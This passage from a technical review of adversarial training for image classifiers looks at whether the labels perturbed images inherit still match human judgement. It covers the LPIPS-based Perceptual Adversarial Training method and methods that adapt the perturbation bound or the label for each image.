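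Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, dropped the time limit. In one experiment, people labeled pictures altered by up to 32 levels as cat or dog. They made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers thought the perturbation might simply have obscured useful parts of the picture.

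Their main experiments used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, with about 390 people in each. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For instance, they might see two versions of a vase of flowers, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to pick the more cat-like one. Across three experiments, they chose the version the networks predicted about 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and was measurable even at 2 levels.

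This effect on perception is real, but it is almost no evidence about whether people would label the pictures differently. All 390 people could have called both pictures a vase and still produced this result. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), an article about the work, reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and that people still see the original class clearly. The inherited label "vase" would then be correct for every such picture. A study of training labels has to ask people what the picture shows, with the original class among the possible answers.

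### Deciding that a label has changed

Even with that question, whether the human label has changed depends on how researchers count the answers. Suppose ten people look at an attacked photograph of a cat and can choose any CIFAR-10 class or "cannot tell". Six say dog, three say cat and one cannot tell. The label changes to dog under a simple majority rule, but not under the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used for MNIST, because only six of the ten agree on a new class.

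The rule used by Bartoldson's group is more lenient towards the original label, since one confident "cat" is enough to make the image valid. If 30% of people would confidently say cat, the rule would pass about 66% of pictures like this one (1 − 0.7³, the chance that at least one of three raters says cat), even though twice as many people see a dog. This is another reason to think that most people would reject the original label of more than 727 images.

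Adversarial training applies no threshold to people's answers. If a picture is labelled as a cat, training pushes the model towards complete certainty in that label, even when most viewers disagree and some are unsure. The share of changed labels alone doesn't show such cases, so the full distribution of answers is more useful.

Offering a way out also changes the result. In the five-person pilot of *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, people gave the original class for 37% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 distance of 8 and answered "cannot tell" for another 37%. That leaves 26% for other classes. Without the "cannot tell" option, those who chose it would have had to guess among ten classes and would usually have been wrong, so the share of apparently changed answers would have risen to about 59%. (The pilot had only 19 judgements at this distance, so the percentages are rough.)

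The number of options matters for the same reason. If ten people guess at random between two classes, at least seven of them will pick the wrong one 17% of the time, and a 70% rule would count that as a changed label. If their guesses are spread over ten classes, seven people will almost never agree by chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested for this kind of artefact by varying the answer options and the selection of images. Agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for such details.

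Low resolution limits how accurately people can label images. In the studies by Sharif's group and in the pilot, people mislabeled 7% to 15% of the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs without any attack. Sharif's group also enlarged the photographs to two and four times their size, which makes them easier to look at but adds no detail. A study therefore has to test the unaltered photographs too and count only the label changes that the perturbation caused.

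A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture keeps more detail of the original animal, which may be why 32 levels raised the untimed error rate by under 5 points in the cat and dog experiment, while 8 levels lowered people's accuracy by 25 points on CIFAR-10. But Bartoldson's group also showed people only the images that had fooled a model, and aimed its attacks at a very robust network. Either of these could explain the difference even if resolution had no effect.

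### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, claims that attacks within 8/255 on his own defence often change what people see. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has the same resolution as CIFAR-10. At a lecture he showed two attacked images with a short list of classes, and most of the audience labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model had. Two chosen images and a short list are weak evidence, for the reasons given above.

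Fort's note also describes an error in an attack that another group had reported as breaking his defence. The group's code measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have moved by 160 levels. Anyone testing human labels at 8/255 should check the finished images against the originals before showing them to people.

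Other recent human tests measure different things. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people judged whether pictures of birds had been tampered with, at 1 to 8 levels, but someone can spot the tampering and still name the bird correctly. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for human evaluation of unrestricted adversarial examples, which don't have to stay within a fixed pixel distance, so it doesn't test the usual bounds either.

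Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a much larger test of robust ImageNet models. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four networks trained at 4/255 labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two classes without a time limit, with ten judgements per picture.

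Each of the four networks predicted people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, so none was clearly closer to people than the others. The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always gave opposite answers, and one was right whenever the other was wrong. People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority answer among the other viewers matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

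Results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models matched individual participants' answers 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. So the models draw some boundaries where people don't. The pictures were chosen to split robust models, which makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary photographs. The comparison included no ordinary models, so the gap can't be attributed to adversarial training. The pictures had no original photograph or inherited label, so the study doesn't measure how often people's labels change within 4/255.

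### A study that would settle the rate

No published study seems to have measured how often people reject the labels used in adversarial training. Such a study would need a random sample of perturbed images from several stages of a standard training run, including images that did not fool the model. Separate groups of people would label the perturbed and unaltered versions, with no time limit and a choice of all ten classes or "cannot tell".

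With 3,000 perturbed images from late in training, the study could measure a 3% rate of changed labels to within about 0.6 points. If it found no changes, the true rate would very probably be below 0.1%. Collecting ten answers for each perturbed image and each original would require 60,000 answers. Participants in the study by Reznik's group gave 203 answers in a session of about 20 minutes, at $12 an hour, so 60,000 answers would take about 300 sessions and cost about $1,200. Choosing from eleven options is slower than choosing from two, but even at several times that price, paying participants would cost little compared with training a large robust model.

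If people changed their answers on almost no CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the inherited labels would be nearly all correct. A rate of several percent would mean that the most robust models were trained on millions of wrong labels. ImageNet would need a separate test at 4/255, with viewers who can tell its dog breeds apart in clean photographs.

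## Measuring similarity as people see it

Pixel distances often don't match people's sense of which changes are large. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola et al., 2018) gives the example of blurring, which people notice easily but which barely changes a picture in L2 terms. Shifting the whole picture sideways by a pixel can produce a large L2 change that people hardly notice. If a distance ranked changes as people do, a trainer could set the bound at the point where people begin to see a difference. Every inherited label within the bound would then be correct, and the model would also learn to ignore slight warps and tints, which a small pixel bound mostly excludes.

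*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a training method. It measures distance with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang's group had developed to judge the output of programs that sharpen, enlarge or colour pictures.

### How LPIPS compares two images

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per channel. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns. LPIPS compares two images through their activations:

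1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers. For AlexNet, a network from 2012, there are five.
2. At each position, rescale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

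As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖²

where l runs over the layers, p over the Nₗ positions in a layer, a and a′ are the rescaled activations of the two images, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its weight in wₗ.

At a single position with two channels, the first image might have activations 3 and 4 and the second 4 and 3. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second image had activations 6 and 8, rescaling would give (0.6, 0.8), the same as for the first image, and the contribution would be zero. LPIPS therefore depends on the pattern of activations at each position, not on their overall strength.

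### Fitting the distance to human judgments

To choose the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments. In most trials, people saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, compression and the typical flaws of image-generating networks.

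Similarity depends partly on what someone attends to. A red circle resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape. The researchers used small patches partly to keep people's attention on low-level appearance and away from what the picture meant.

For each trial, LPIPS computes a distance for each distorted version. A small second network uses these two distances to predict which version people chose, and training adjusts the LPIPS weights to improve the prediction. In the simplest variant, the image network stays fixed and only the channel weights change (1,472 numbers for VGG, another older network).

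Averaged over six test sets, the classification networks agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time before any fitting, compared with 63.2% for L2. People agreed with each other only 73.9% of the time, because many trials were close calls. When four people in five prefer one version, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Fitting the weights added between 0.3 and 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs. Retraining the whole network on the judgments worked better on the distortions used for training but worse on the output of real programs. Most of the agreement with people thus comes from the network's original training.

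In 2018, Zhang's group found that features better suited to classification also tended to match human similarity judgments better. This no longer seems to hold in general. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which more accurate classifiers could give worse LPIPS distances, so someone training a model can't simply use the most accurate classifier available. Those human judgments are still a standard test of similarity measures, and *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) uses them to evaluate its own.

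For adversarial training, the data have two gaps. None of the distortions came from an attack on a classifier, and nobody asked people what the patches showed.

### Searching within an LPIPS bound

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the true perceptual distance, an ideal measure with a threshold below which people cannot tell two images apart. Nobody can compute this distance, so they replace it with LPIPS and call the resulting set of permitted images the neural perceptual threat model. Their version of LPIPS takes the square root of the sum and sets all the weights to 1, so it uses none of the human similarity judgments.

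An attack must raise the classifier's loss while keeping the LPIPS distance at or below ε. Under an L∞ bound, a step that goes too far is easy to correct by clipping each pixel. An LPIPS bound has no equally simple correction, because the shape of the permitted region depends on a neural network.

Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), uses a local approximation. For a small change δ to the pixels, the LPIPS distance is about ‖Jδ‖, where J is a matrix that records how much each rescaled activation responds to each pixel. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of LPIPS size η is

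δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖

Suppose an image has two pixels that affect the loss equally, but a change to the first moves the activations ten times as far as the same change to the second. An L2 attack would change both pixels by the same amount. A PPGD step of size 0.5 changes the first pixel by 0.005 and the second by almost 0.5. An LPIPS bound therefore allows large changes in directions where the network's activations hardly respond, and only small changes in directions where they respond strongly.

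For real images the matrix is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the step with five rounds of a standard iterative method. If a step takes the image outside the bound, the attack moves it back inside.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), adds a penalty to the objective and maximises

loss − λ · max(0, d − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with the distance outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and takes a series of gradient steps, which shrink from ε to ε/10 in LPIPS size. If the image ends up outside the bound, the attack multiplies λ by ten and continues. After five rounds, it moves any image still outside the bound back inside.

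### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) keeps the objective of Mądry's group, including the inherited labels, but limits the inner search by LPIPS distance instead of L∞ distance. The algorithm attacks only the training images that the model classifies correctly when they are unaltered. It adds a little noise to these images, runs ten steps of a faster version of LPA, computes the loss with the original labels and updates the model. The faster attack makes a single pass, during which λ rises from 1 to 10, and skips the final step of bringing images that exceed the bound back inside it.

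Laidlaw's group tried measuring the distance with two networks, a fixed AlexNet and the classifier being trained. With the classifier, the distance changed as it learned.

They tested the method on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five attacks that PAT had not used in training. These were L∞ at 4/255, L2 at about 4.7, a JPEG attack that alters the image's compressed form, StAdv, which warps the image slightly, and ReColorAdv, which shifts its colours. All the classifiers were ResNet-50s. The last column gives the share of images that a classifier got right under all five attacks.

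| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

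PAT with the AlexNet distance matches L2 training almost exactly on clean images and on the first three attacks, and does much better on warps and colour shifts. Both versions of PAT have lower clean accuracy than L∞ training and about ten points less L∞ robustness. The L∞ and L2 figures come from AutoAttack. The other three attacks were less thorough, so their figures may overstate every model's robustness.

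On CIFAR-10, where the test used four attacks and omitted JPEG, PAT with the AlexNet distance withstood all four on 27.8% of images. Training directly on the worst of the four attacks reached only 21.4%, but its accuracy on clean images was higher, at 84.0% compared with PAT's 71.6%. PAT's advantage is in resisting several kinds of attack at once. Against L∞ attacks at 8/255 alone, the two PAT models scored about 30%, compared with 49% for ordinary L∞ training. The most robust models in Bunzel's 2026 catalogue have since scored far higher than both at that bound.

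Some of that advantage comes from training on larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with PAT had 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for one trained on StAdv itself. When Laidlaw's group doubled the bound used in StAdv training, the latter figure rose to 76.1%. When they reduced the bound from 1 to 0.7 in PAT with the AlexNet distance, accuracy under all four attacks fell from 27.8% to 16.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 80.0%.

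Skipping the final correction also makes the true training bound larger than the stated one. In a CIFAR-10 run with a stated bound of 0.5, adding the correction cut accuracy under all four attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. An uncorrected run with a stated bound of 0.4 scored 4.9%. Even if people had approved every image within 0.5, the uncorrected run at that bound would have trained on some images beyond it.

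### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matched human perception by showing online participants a photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them. Participants said whether the two were the same or different, giving about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The altered pictures came from attacks on classifiers trained to resist those same attacks. The table gives the share of "different" answers for three bound sizes.

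| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (about 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For comparison, people called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time.

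Across these attacks and bounds, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a change. Even distances from a network with random weights matched people's perception better than L2 did. But averages can correlate strongly despite large exceptions. At the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the PPGD changes and 27% of the LPA changes. The two attacks may use different amounts of the permitted distance, but the more visible images are the concern in training.

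Participants in the study did not have to say what the pictures showed, but the results are still relevant to labels, because an altered picture that people can't distinguish from the original must keep its label. The share of "different" answers is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of changed labels. The true share is probably much lower, since people can notice a tint on a dog and still see a dog. For the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255, the limit is about 11% of labels. For LPA, it is 27% at an LPIPS bound of 0.5 and 45% at a bound of 1. PAT with the AlexNet distance used a bound of 1 on CIFAR-10, but the human study did not include that dataset's tiny pictures.

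### Whether an LPIPS bound keeps label-changing images out

Tramèr and colleagues wanted a distance that excludes images people would label differently, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues wanted one that includes every change people cannot see. On ImageNet-100, LPA also broke almost every test image that an L2 or StAdv attack could break, along with many others. In that sense, Laidlaw and colleagues' distance widened the set of attacks. This creates no wrong labels as long as every added image is indistinguishable from its original, but the training includes no check for this.

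Small objects are a likely weak point of LPIPS. Tramèr and colleagues objected to L2 because a change that is small in L2 can cover up a small object, such as a bird in a landscape. LPIPS averages over all positions in a layer, so a change to a small part of the picture adds little to the distance. AlexNet's activations are never negative, so after rescaling, the squared difference at one position is at most 2. If a change affected only a fraction f of the positions in each of the five layers, the LPIPS distance would be at most √(10f). When f is 2.5%, this limit is 0.5. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, 2.5% of the area is a square of about 35 × 35 pixels, enough to hold a small bird.

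This calculation is rough. In the deeper layers, each position depends on a large part of the picture, so the change would spread further and raise the distance. But the difference at most positions would be well below the maximum, so a larger object might fit within the bound. A simple test would be to ask people to name the objects in such pictures.

Addepalli and colleagues made a more direct comparison on CIFAR-10. They measured LPIPS distances for images from attacks on an ordinary network, where the perturbations tend to look like noise, and from attacks on an adversarially trained network, where they tend to resemble another class. The distances for the two sets overlapped too much to tell them apart when LPIPS used the standard AlexNet, but separated them well when it used an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

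The researchers called the first set label-preserving and the second label-changing based on which network the attack had targeted, without asking people to label the images. This may explain much of the result. An attack on a robust network has to change that network's activations to change its output, so an LPIPS distance measured with a similar robust network will be large. Attacks on an ordinary network hardly affect a robust one, so their distances will be small. The same separation would appear even if people gave every image its original label. The two networks used to measure distance also had different architectures.

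Independent evidence supports using a robust network. Engstrom's and Nanda's groups found that pictures with similar representations in a robust network usually look alike to people, and that this is far less true of ordinary networks. LPIPS computed from a robust network is therefore plausibly better than LPIPS from an ordinary one at excluding label-changing images. Confirming this would require human labels for both sets, with each set including pictures that keep their class and pictures that change it.

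### A distance that can itself be attacked

LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so it can have the same weakness that adversarial training is meant to fix. A search that can fool a classifier can also find images for which the LPIPS distance is misleading. It may find an image that looks unchanged but has a large distance. That image is left out of training, so it does no harm to the labels. The search may also find an image that looks different but has a small distance, which then enters training with a label that may be wrong.

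The two-pixel example shows why the harmful case is a particular risk. PPGD puts most of its change where the distance network's activations respond least. This works as intended if people are equally insensitive there, but otherwise the search tends towards changes that people can see but the distance does not count.

Laidlaw's group showed how much the choice of distance network matters by attacking the same PAT-trained ResNet-50 with LPA twice. The classifier kept 53.8% accuracy when the attack measured distance with the classifier itself, but only 2.4% when it used AlexNet. To make the two bounds comparable, the group had set the AlexNet bound twice as high, because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. The most likely reason for the gap is that an attack can't easily change a classifier's answer without also changing its internal activations, but it can often find changes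 that affect the classifier and hardly affect AlexNet.

The classifier's own distance is less safe than it looks. As training makes the classifier less sensitive to some kind of change, its distance for that change shrinks too, so the same bound allows larger changes of that kind. If the classifier stopped responding to a difference that people use to tell two classes apart, its distance would no longer limit that difference. Laidlaw and colleagues pointed out that even a network with random weights gives distances closer to human perception than L2, so the training images should be reasonable from the start. This addresses only the first few epochs, not what happens later in training.

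Measuring distance with an adversarially trained network, as Addepalli and colleagues did, makes the measure harder to fool with faint perturbations. But if adversarial training has made the network excessively invariant, the measure will have the same fault. For example, a network trained on MNIST at an L∞ bound of 0.3 might be used to measure the distance between a 3 and one of the altered 3s that people read as a 5. The network classifies both as a 3, so the activations that decide its answer are probably similar, and the distance may well be small. The altered digit would then count as a safe training image because the network does not respond to the change that makes people read it as a 5.

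The same difficulty affects a proof that Addepalli's group gave for their LPIPS penalty. They showed that an attack which maximises the loss minus λ times the LPIPS distance must preserve the human label if λ is large enough. The proof assumes the point in dispute, that a robust network's activations change substantially whenever the human label changes. A large enough λ would in any case stop the attack from changing the picture much. In practice they chose λ = 1 after looking at the resulting pictures.

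### Counting steps that people cannot see

Another approach defines distance directly from human comparisons. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) calls two inputs indiscriminable, or Doppelgängers, if a person cannot tell them apart in a given context. The distance between two inputs depends on the shortest chain connecting them in which each input is indiscriminable from the next. If that chain has n links, the distance is n/(n + 1). Doppelgängers are therefore at distance 1/2, and inputs two links apart are at 2/3. Inputs with no chain between them are at distance 1.

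Suppose people can tell two weights apart only if one is at least 10% heavier. They can't distinguish 100 grams from 109, or 109 from 118, but they can distinguish 100 from 118. Any two weights are connected by a chain like this, in which each weight is indistinguishable from the next. Anyone who divides the weights into "light" and "heavy" must therefore separate some pair that nobody can tell apart, wherever the dividing line falls. Kamberov proves more generally that if such chains connect all inputs, every classifier that uses two or more labels gives different labels to some pair that people can't tell apart.

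The same seems to be true of photographs if every possible arrangement of pixels counts as an input. A fade from a dog to a cat, in steps too small to see, is a chain of this kind. A classifier whose label stays the same under every imperceptible change to every possible picture would then have to give every picture the same label. As with the earlier argument about connected regions, the solution is to require robustness only around real photographs, most of which are many steps from a picture that people would label differently.

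Kamberov also argues that accuracy and this kind of robustness need not conflict. Suppose each class makes up 10% of all inputs and every input's Doppelgängers make up at least 0.1%. If a classifier gets more than 99% of each class right, its mistakes in each class make up less than 0.1% of all inputs. That is too few to include all of any input's Doppelgängers, so every misclassified input has a Doppelgänger that the classifier gets right. Fixing the remaining mistakes then improves both accuracy and robustness. The result assumes that no chains connect the classes, but the fading example shows that this is false for arbitrary pictures. For photographs, any one picture's Doppelgängers would also make up such a tiny share of all inputs that the required accuracy would be close to 100%.

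The definition avoids the circularity of LPIPS because it depends on people instead of a network. But no training algorithm can compute it, because someone would have to compare the pictures, and the answers would vary with the person and the viewing conditions. Kamberov's paper is theoretical and reports no training experiments. The distance also counts every kind of visible difference, so a few visible changes to the lighting in a picture of a dog could count as much as a few changes that make the dog look like a wolf.

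### Penalising perturbations that fit the picture

Addepalli and colleagues used an alternative to LPIPS in training. A perturbation that makes a frog look like a deer has to follow the shapes in that photograph, whereas a noise-like one would look much the same on any picture. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether a perturbation was made for the image it was shown with or for another image. They then penalized the attack whenever the discriminator's output indicated a match.

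They compared the two penalties in otherwise identical training up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is against the GAMA attack.

| Penalty on the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| LPIPS | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| Discriminator | 80.56% | 50.75% | 22.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the discriminator raised clean accuracy about as much as LPIPS did, so a perceptual distance isn't the only way to get the benefit there. On CIFAR-100, the discriminator added only about 0.4 points, while LPIPS added 1.8. The earlier caveat about weaker training attacks applies to both penalties.

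### How reliable the distance has to be

Addepalli's group cited Tramèr and colleagues' lemma on perfectly aligned distances as a reason to keep an L∞ bound instead of looking for a perceptual one. But training only needs the distance to be reliable close to the training images, and even there it can wrongly exclude some harmless changes. Those mistakes leave the model less robust than it could be, but they don't train it on wrong labels. The distance only has to exclude images whose label has changed.

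The lemma is therefore no obstacle, but the distance has to be reliable in a stricter sense than the tests of LPIPS measured. Those tests measured how well LPIPS agreed with people on average, whereas adversarial training searches for the worst case and so tends to find the images where the distance is wrong. A distance that was right about 99.9% of the images near a photograph could still lead to a wrong label if the attack found one of the others.

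A very small L∞ bound already meets this stricter standard, so a perceptual distance is worth the extra trouble only if it allows more harmless changes without also allowing changes that would alter people's labels. PAT's results on warps and colour shifts are good evidence that LPIPS allows more harmless changes. The evidence that it excludes label-changing ones is much weaker, because people in the human study only said whether they saw a difference, and Addepalli's comparison had no human labels.

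A trainer can reduce the risk by using both kinds of distance. PAT relies on LPIPS alone, so an error in LPIPS can let in an image that has changed a great deal. Addepalli and colleagues applied their LPIPS penalty inside an L∞ bound of 16/255, so no pixel value could change by more than 16 levels even where LPIPS failed. However, the L∞ bound also excludes many of the larger harmless changes, such as recolouring, that a perceptual distance is meant to allow.

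## Adjusting the bound and the label image by image

A trainer can also keep the pixel distance and vary the bound or the label from one image to the next. If the trainer knew the size of the smallest perturbation that would change how people would label each image, L∞ distance could be enough without any measure of perceptual similarity. If the trainer could change the label to match the perturbed image, even a large bound would do little harm.

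### Contrast and the distance to a new label

Contrast is one property that affects the distance. Addepalli and colleagues proposed that low-contrast images change their human label at smaller bounds than high-contrast ones. Suppose an object's pixels have the value 120 and the background has the value 110. With a bound of 8 levels, an attack can lower the object to 112 and raise the background to 118, which reverses the edge. If the object is at 200 and the background at 50, the same attack still leaves a difference of 134 levels. In general, a bound of half the difference is enough to erase an edge, which is why a bound of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit grey.

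An attack that erases an edge must also draw new shapes to create a new class. Under a bound of 8 levels, it can increase the contrast between a shape and its surroundings by at most 16 levels. Such faint shapes can dominate a murky photograph but are hard to notice in a crisp one.

Addepalli's group supported the idea with examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Low-contrast pictures seemed to change class at bounds where high-contrast ones still looked like the originals. They set the limit of imperceptible change for SVHN at 4/255 instead of 8/255 because many of its house numbers have low contrast. They judged the pictures by eye and described the link between contrast and class change as a hypothesis. They used contrast to sort test images, not to set training bounds. One advantage of a contrast-based bound over the methods below is that it could be computed from the photograph alone, without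 a classifier.

### Bounds that follow the model's answers

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, gave every training image its own bound. They argued that the usual bound of 8/255 is impossible to satisfy on CIFAR-10, because the permitted regions around images of different classes overlap. They illustrated this with a photograph of a bird whose permitted region contains pictures of deer. Those deer pictures are not in the training set, and Yang's group found that the regions around the training images do not overlap. The objection therefore holds only for images outside the training set.

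The method stores a bound for each image and updates it on every pass through the data. It first runs PGD at a slightly larger bound. If the network's answer doesn't change, that larger bound becomes the candidate. Otherwise the method runs PGD at the stored bound, and if the answer changes there too, the candidate is a slightly smaller bound. The new bound is a weighted average of the stored bound and the candidate.

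Suppose the stored bound is 8 levels, the step is 2, and the new bound is the equally weighted average of the stored bound and a candidate. If the network withstands an attack at 10 levels, the candidate is 10 and the new bound is 9. On the next pass, attacks at 11 and at 9 both succeed, so the candidate is 7 and the bound returns to 8. An untrained network changes its answers so easily that all the bounds would shrink toward zero, so training usually begins with ten epochs at a uniform bound. If the network misclassifies an image without any attack, it trains on that image unperturbed.

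The table compares this with training at a fixed bound of 8/255. Robust accuracy is against 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed bound | Clean, own bounds | Robust, fixed bound | Robust, own bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
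| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed bound from 1 to 8 levels, and the adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore not due only to a smaller average bound, which would also raise it.

On ImageNet, where the fixed bound was 16/255, the results were more mixed. A ResNet-50 with individual bounds had 62.71% clean accuracy, compared with 50.99% for the fixed bound. It was also more robust at 8/255 (54.63% against 49.11%), but much less so at 16/255 (22.72% against 35.82%). Some of the attacked images at 16/255 may no longer have shown their original class, so part of that loss may be harmless. Nobody labelled these images, so it is unknown how much.

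Balaji's group found that images with small bounds often looked ambiguous and turned into another class at 16 levels, while images with large bounds stayed clear. The result is encouraging, although the researchers chose and judged the examples themselves.

### Stopping the attack early

Friendly Adversarial Training keeps one bound for all images but often stops the attack before reaching it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, were concerned that PGD keeps pushing an image long after the network has misclassified it. Their attack checks the network's prediction at each step and stops a set number of steps, τ, after the first mistake. With ten steps allowed and τ = 1, an image that the network first misclassifies after step 4 gets one more step and then enters training. An image that the network never misclassifies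 gets all ten steps. Setting τ = 10 gives ordinary PGD.

Zhang and colleagues call the problem "cross-over mixture". In one test, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted its internal representations. After 20 full steps of PGD, the two classes were thoroughly mixed, but when the attack stopped at the first mistake, they stayed mostly separate. The mixing was in the network's representations, so it doesn't show that people would have confused the pictures.

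Addepalli's group later tested the method with stronger attacks on ResNet-18. At a training bound of 16/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy from 64.93% to 75.27% and AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 46.21% to 47.34%, but accuracy against gradient attacks at 16/255 fell from 26.73% to 22.93%. At the usual training bound of 8/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy by about three points and lowered robust accuracy by less than one. The method helps most at the larger bound, where a fixed bound does the most damage. Newer methods still lose clean accuracy at large bounds. With *SORA* (2026), a fast form of adversarial training that adapts its step size, clean accuracy dropped from 79.90% to 67.66% when the training bound rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

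### Changing the bound and the label together

Both methods keep the inherited label at full strength. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT* (customised adversarial training), objected that an image pushed right up to the boundary between two classes should have a label of 50% for each, not 100% for the original. Their method starts every image at a bound of zero and raises it by a small fixed amount whenever an attack at the larger bound fails, up to 8/255. It also softens the label as the bound grows:

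new label = (1 − cε) × original label + cε × random label

Here ε is the image's own bound on the 0–1 scale, and c is a constant, which Cheng and colleagues set to 10. The random label is a randomly drawn set of class probabilities. At a bound of 8/255, cε is about 0.31, so the original class keeps 69% of the weight, plus whatever the random label adds. At 1/255, it keeps 96%.

The formula doesn't quite follow from the argument for it. Each image's bound is supposed to end near the network's decision boundary, so every image should get a label near 50%, however small its bound. Instead, an ambiguous photograph with a bound of 1/255 keeps an almost certain label, and a clear photograph with a bound of 8/255 gets the softest one. The random part of the label also doesn't depend on what the picture now looks like, so a frog that has come to resemble a deer is as likely to receive extra weight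 for "truck" as for "deer".

Cheng's group reported 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against 20-step PGD. The robust figure is probably much too high. The same model scored only 61.88% when the attack used a different loss, and the researchers noted that networks trained on smoothed labels tend to do better against PGD than against that other attack. They did not test with AutoAttack, which came out in the same year. Four years later, the best network from Bartoldson's group scored close to 73.38% under AutoAttack, after training on far more images. An ablation on a smaller network suggested that individual bounds and soft labels should be used together, since neither helped much alone.

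*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the images in each batch by the network's confidence, sets each image's bound by its rank, and adjusts the soft labels at the same time.

### When the model is wrong

All of these methods use the network being trained to estimate where the class changes, because they have no access to people's answers. The earlier line example shows the risk. People put the boundary between A and B at 0.5, and the training points are 0.3 (A) and 0.9 (B).

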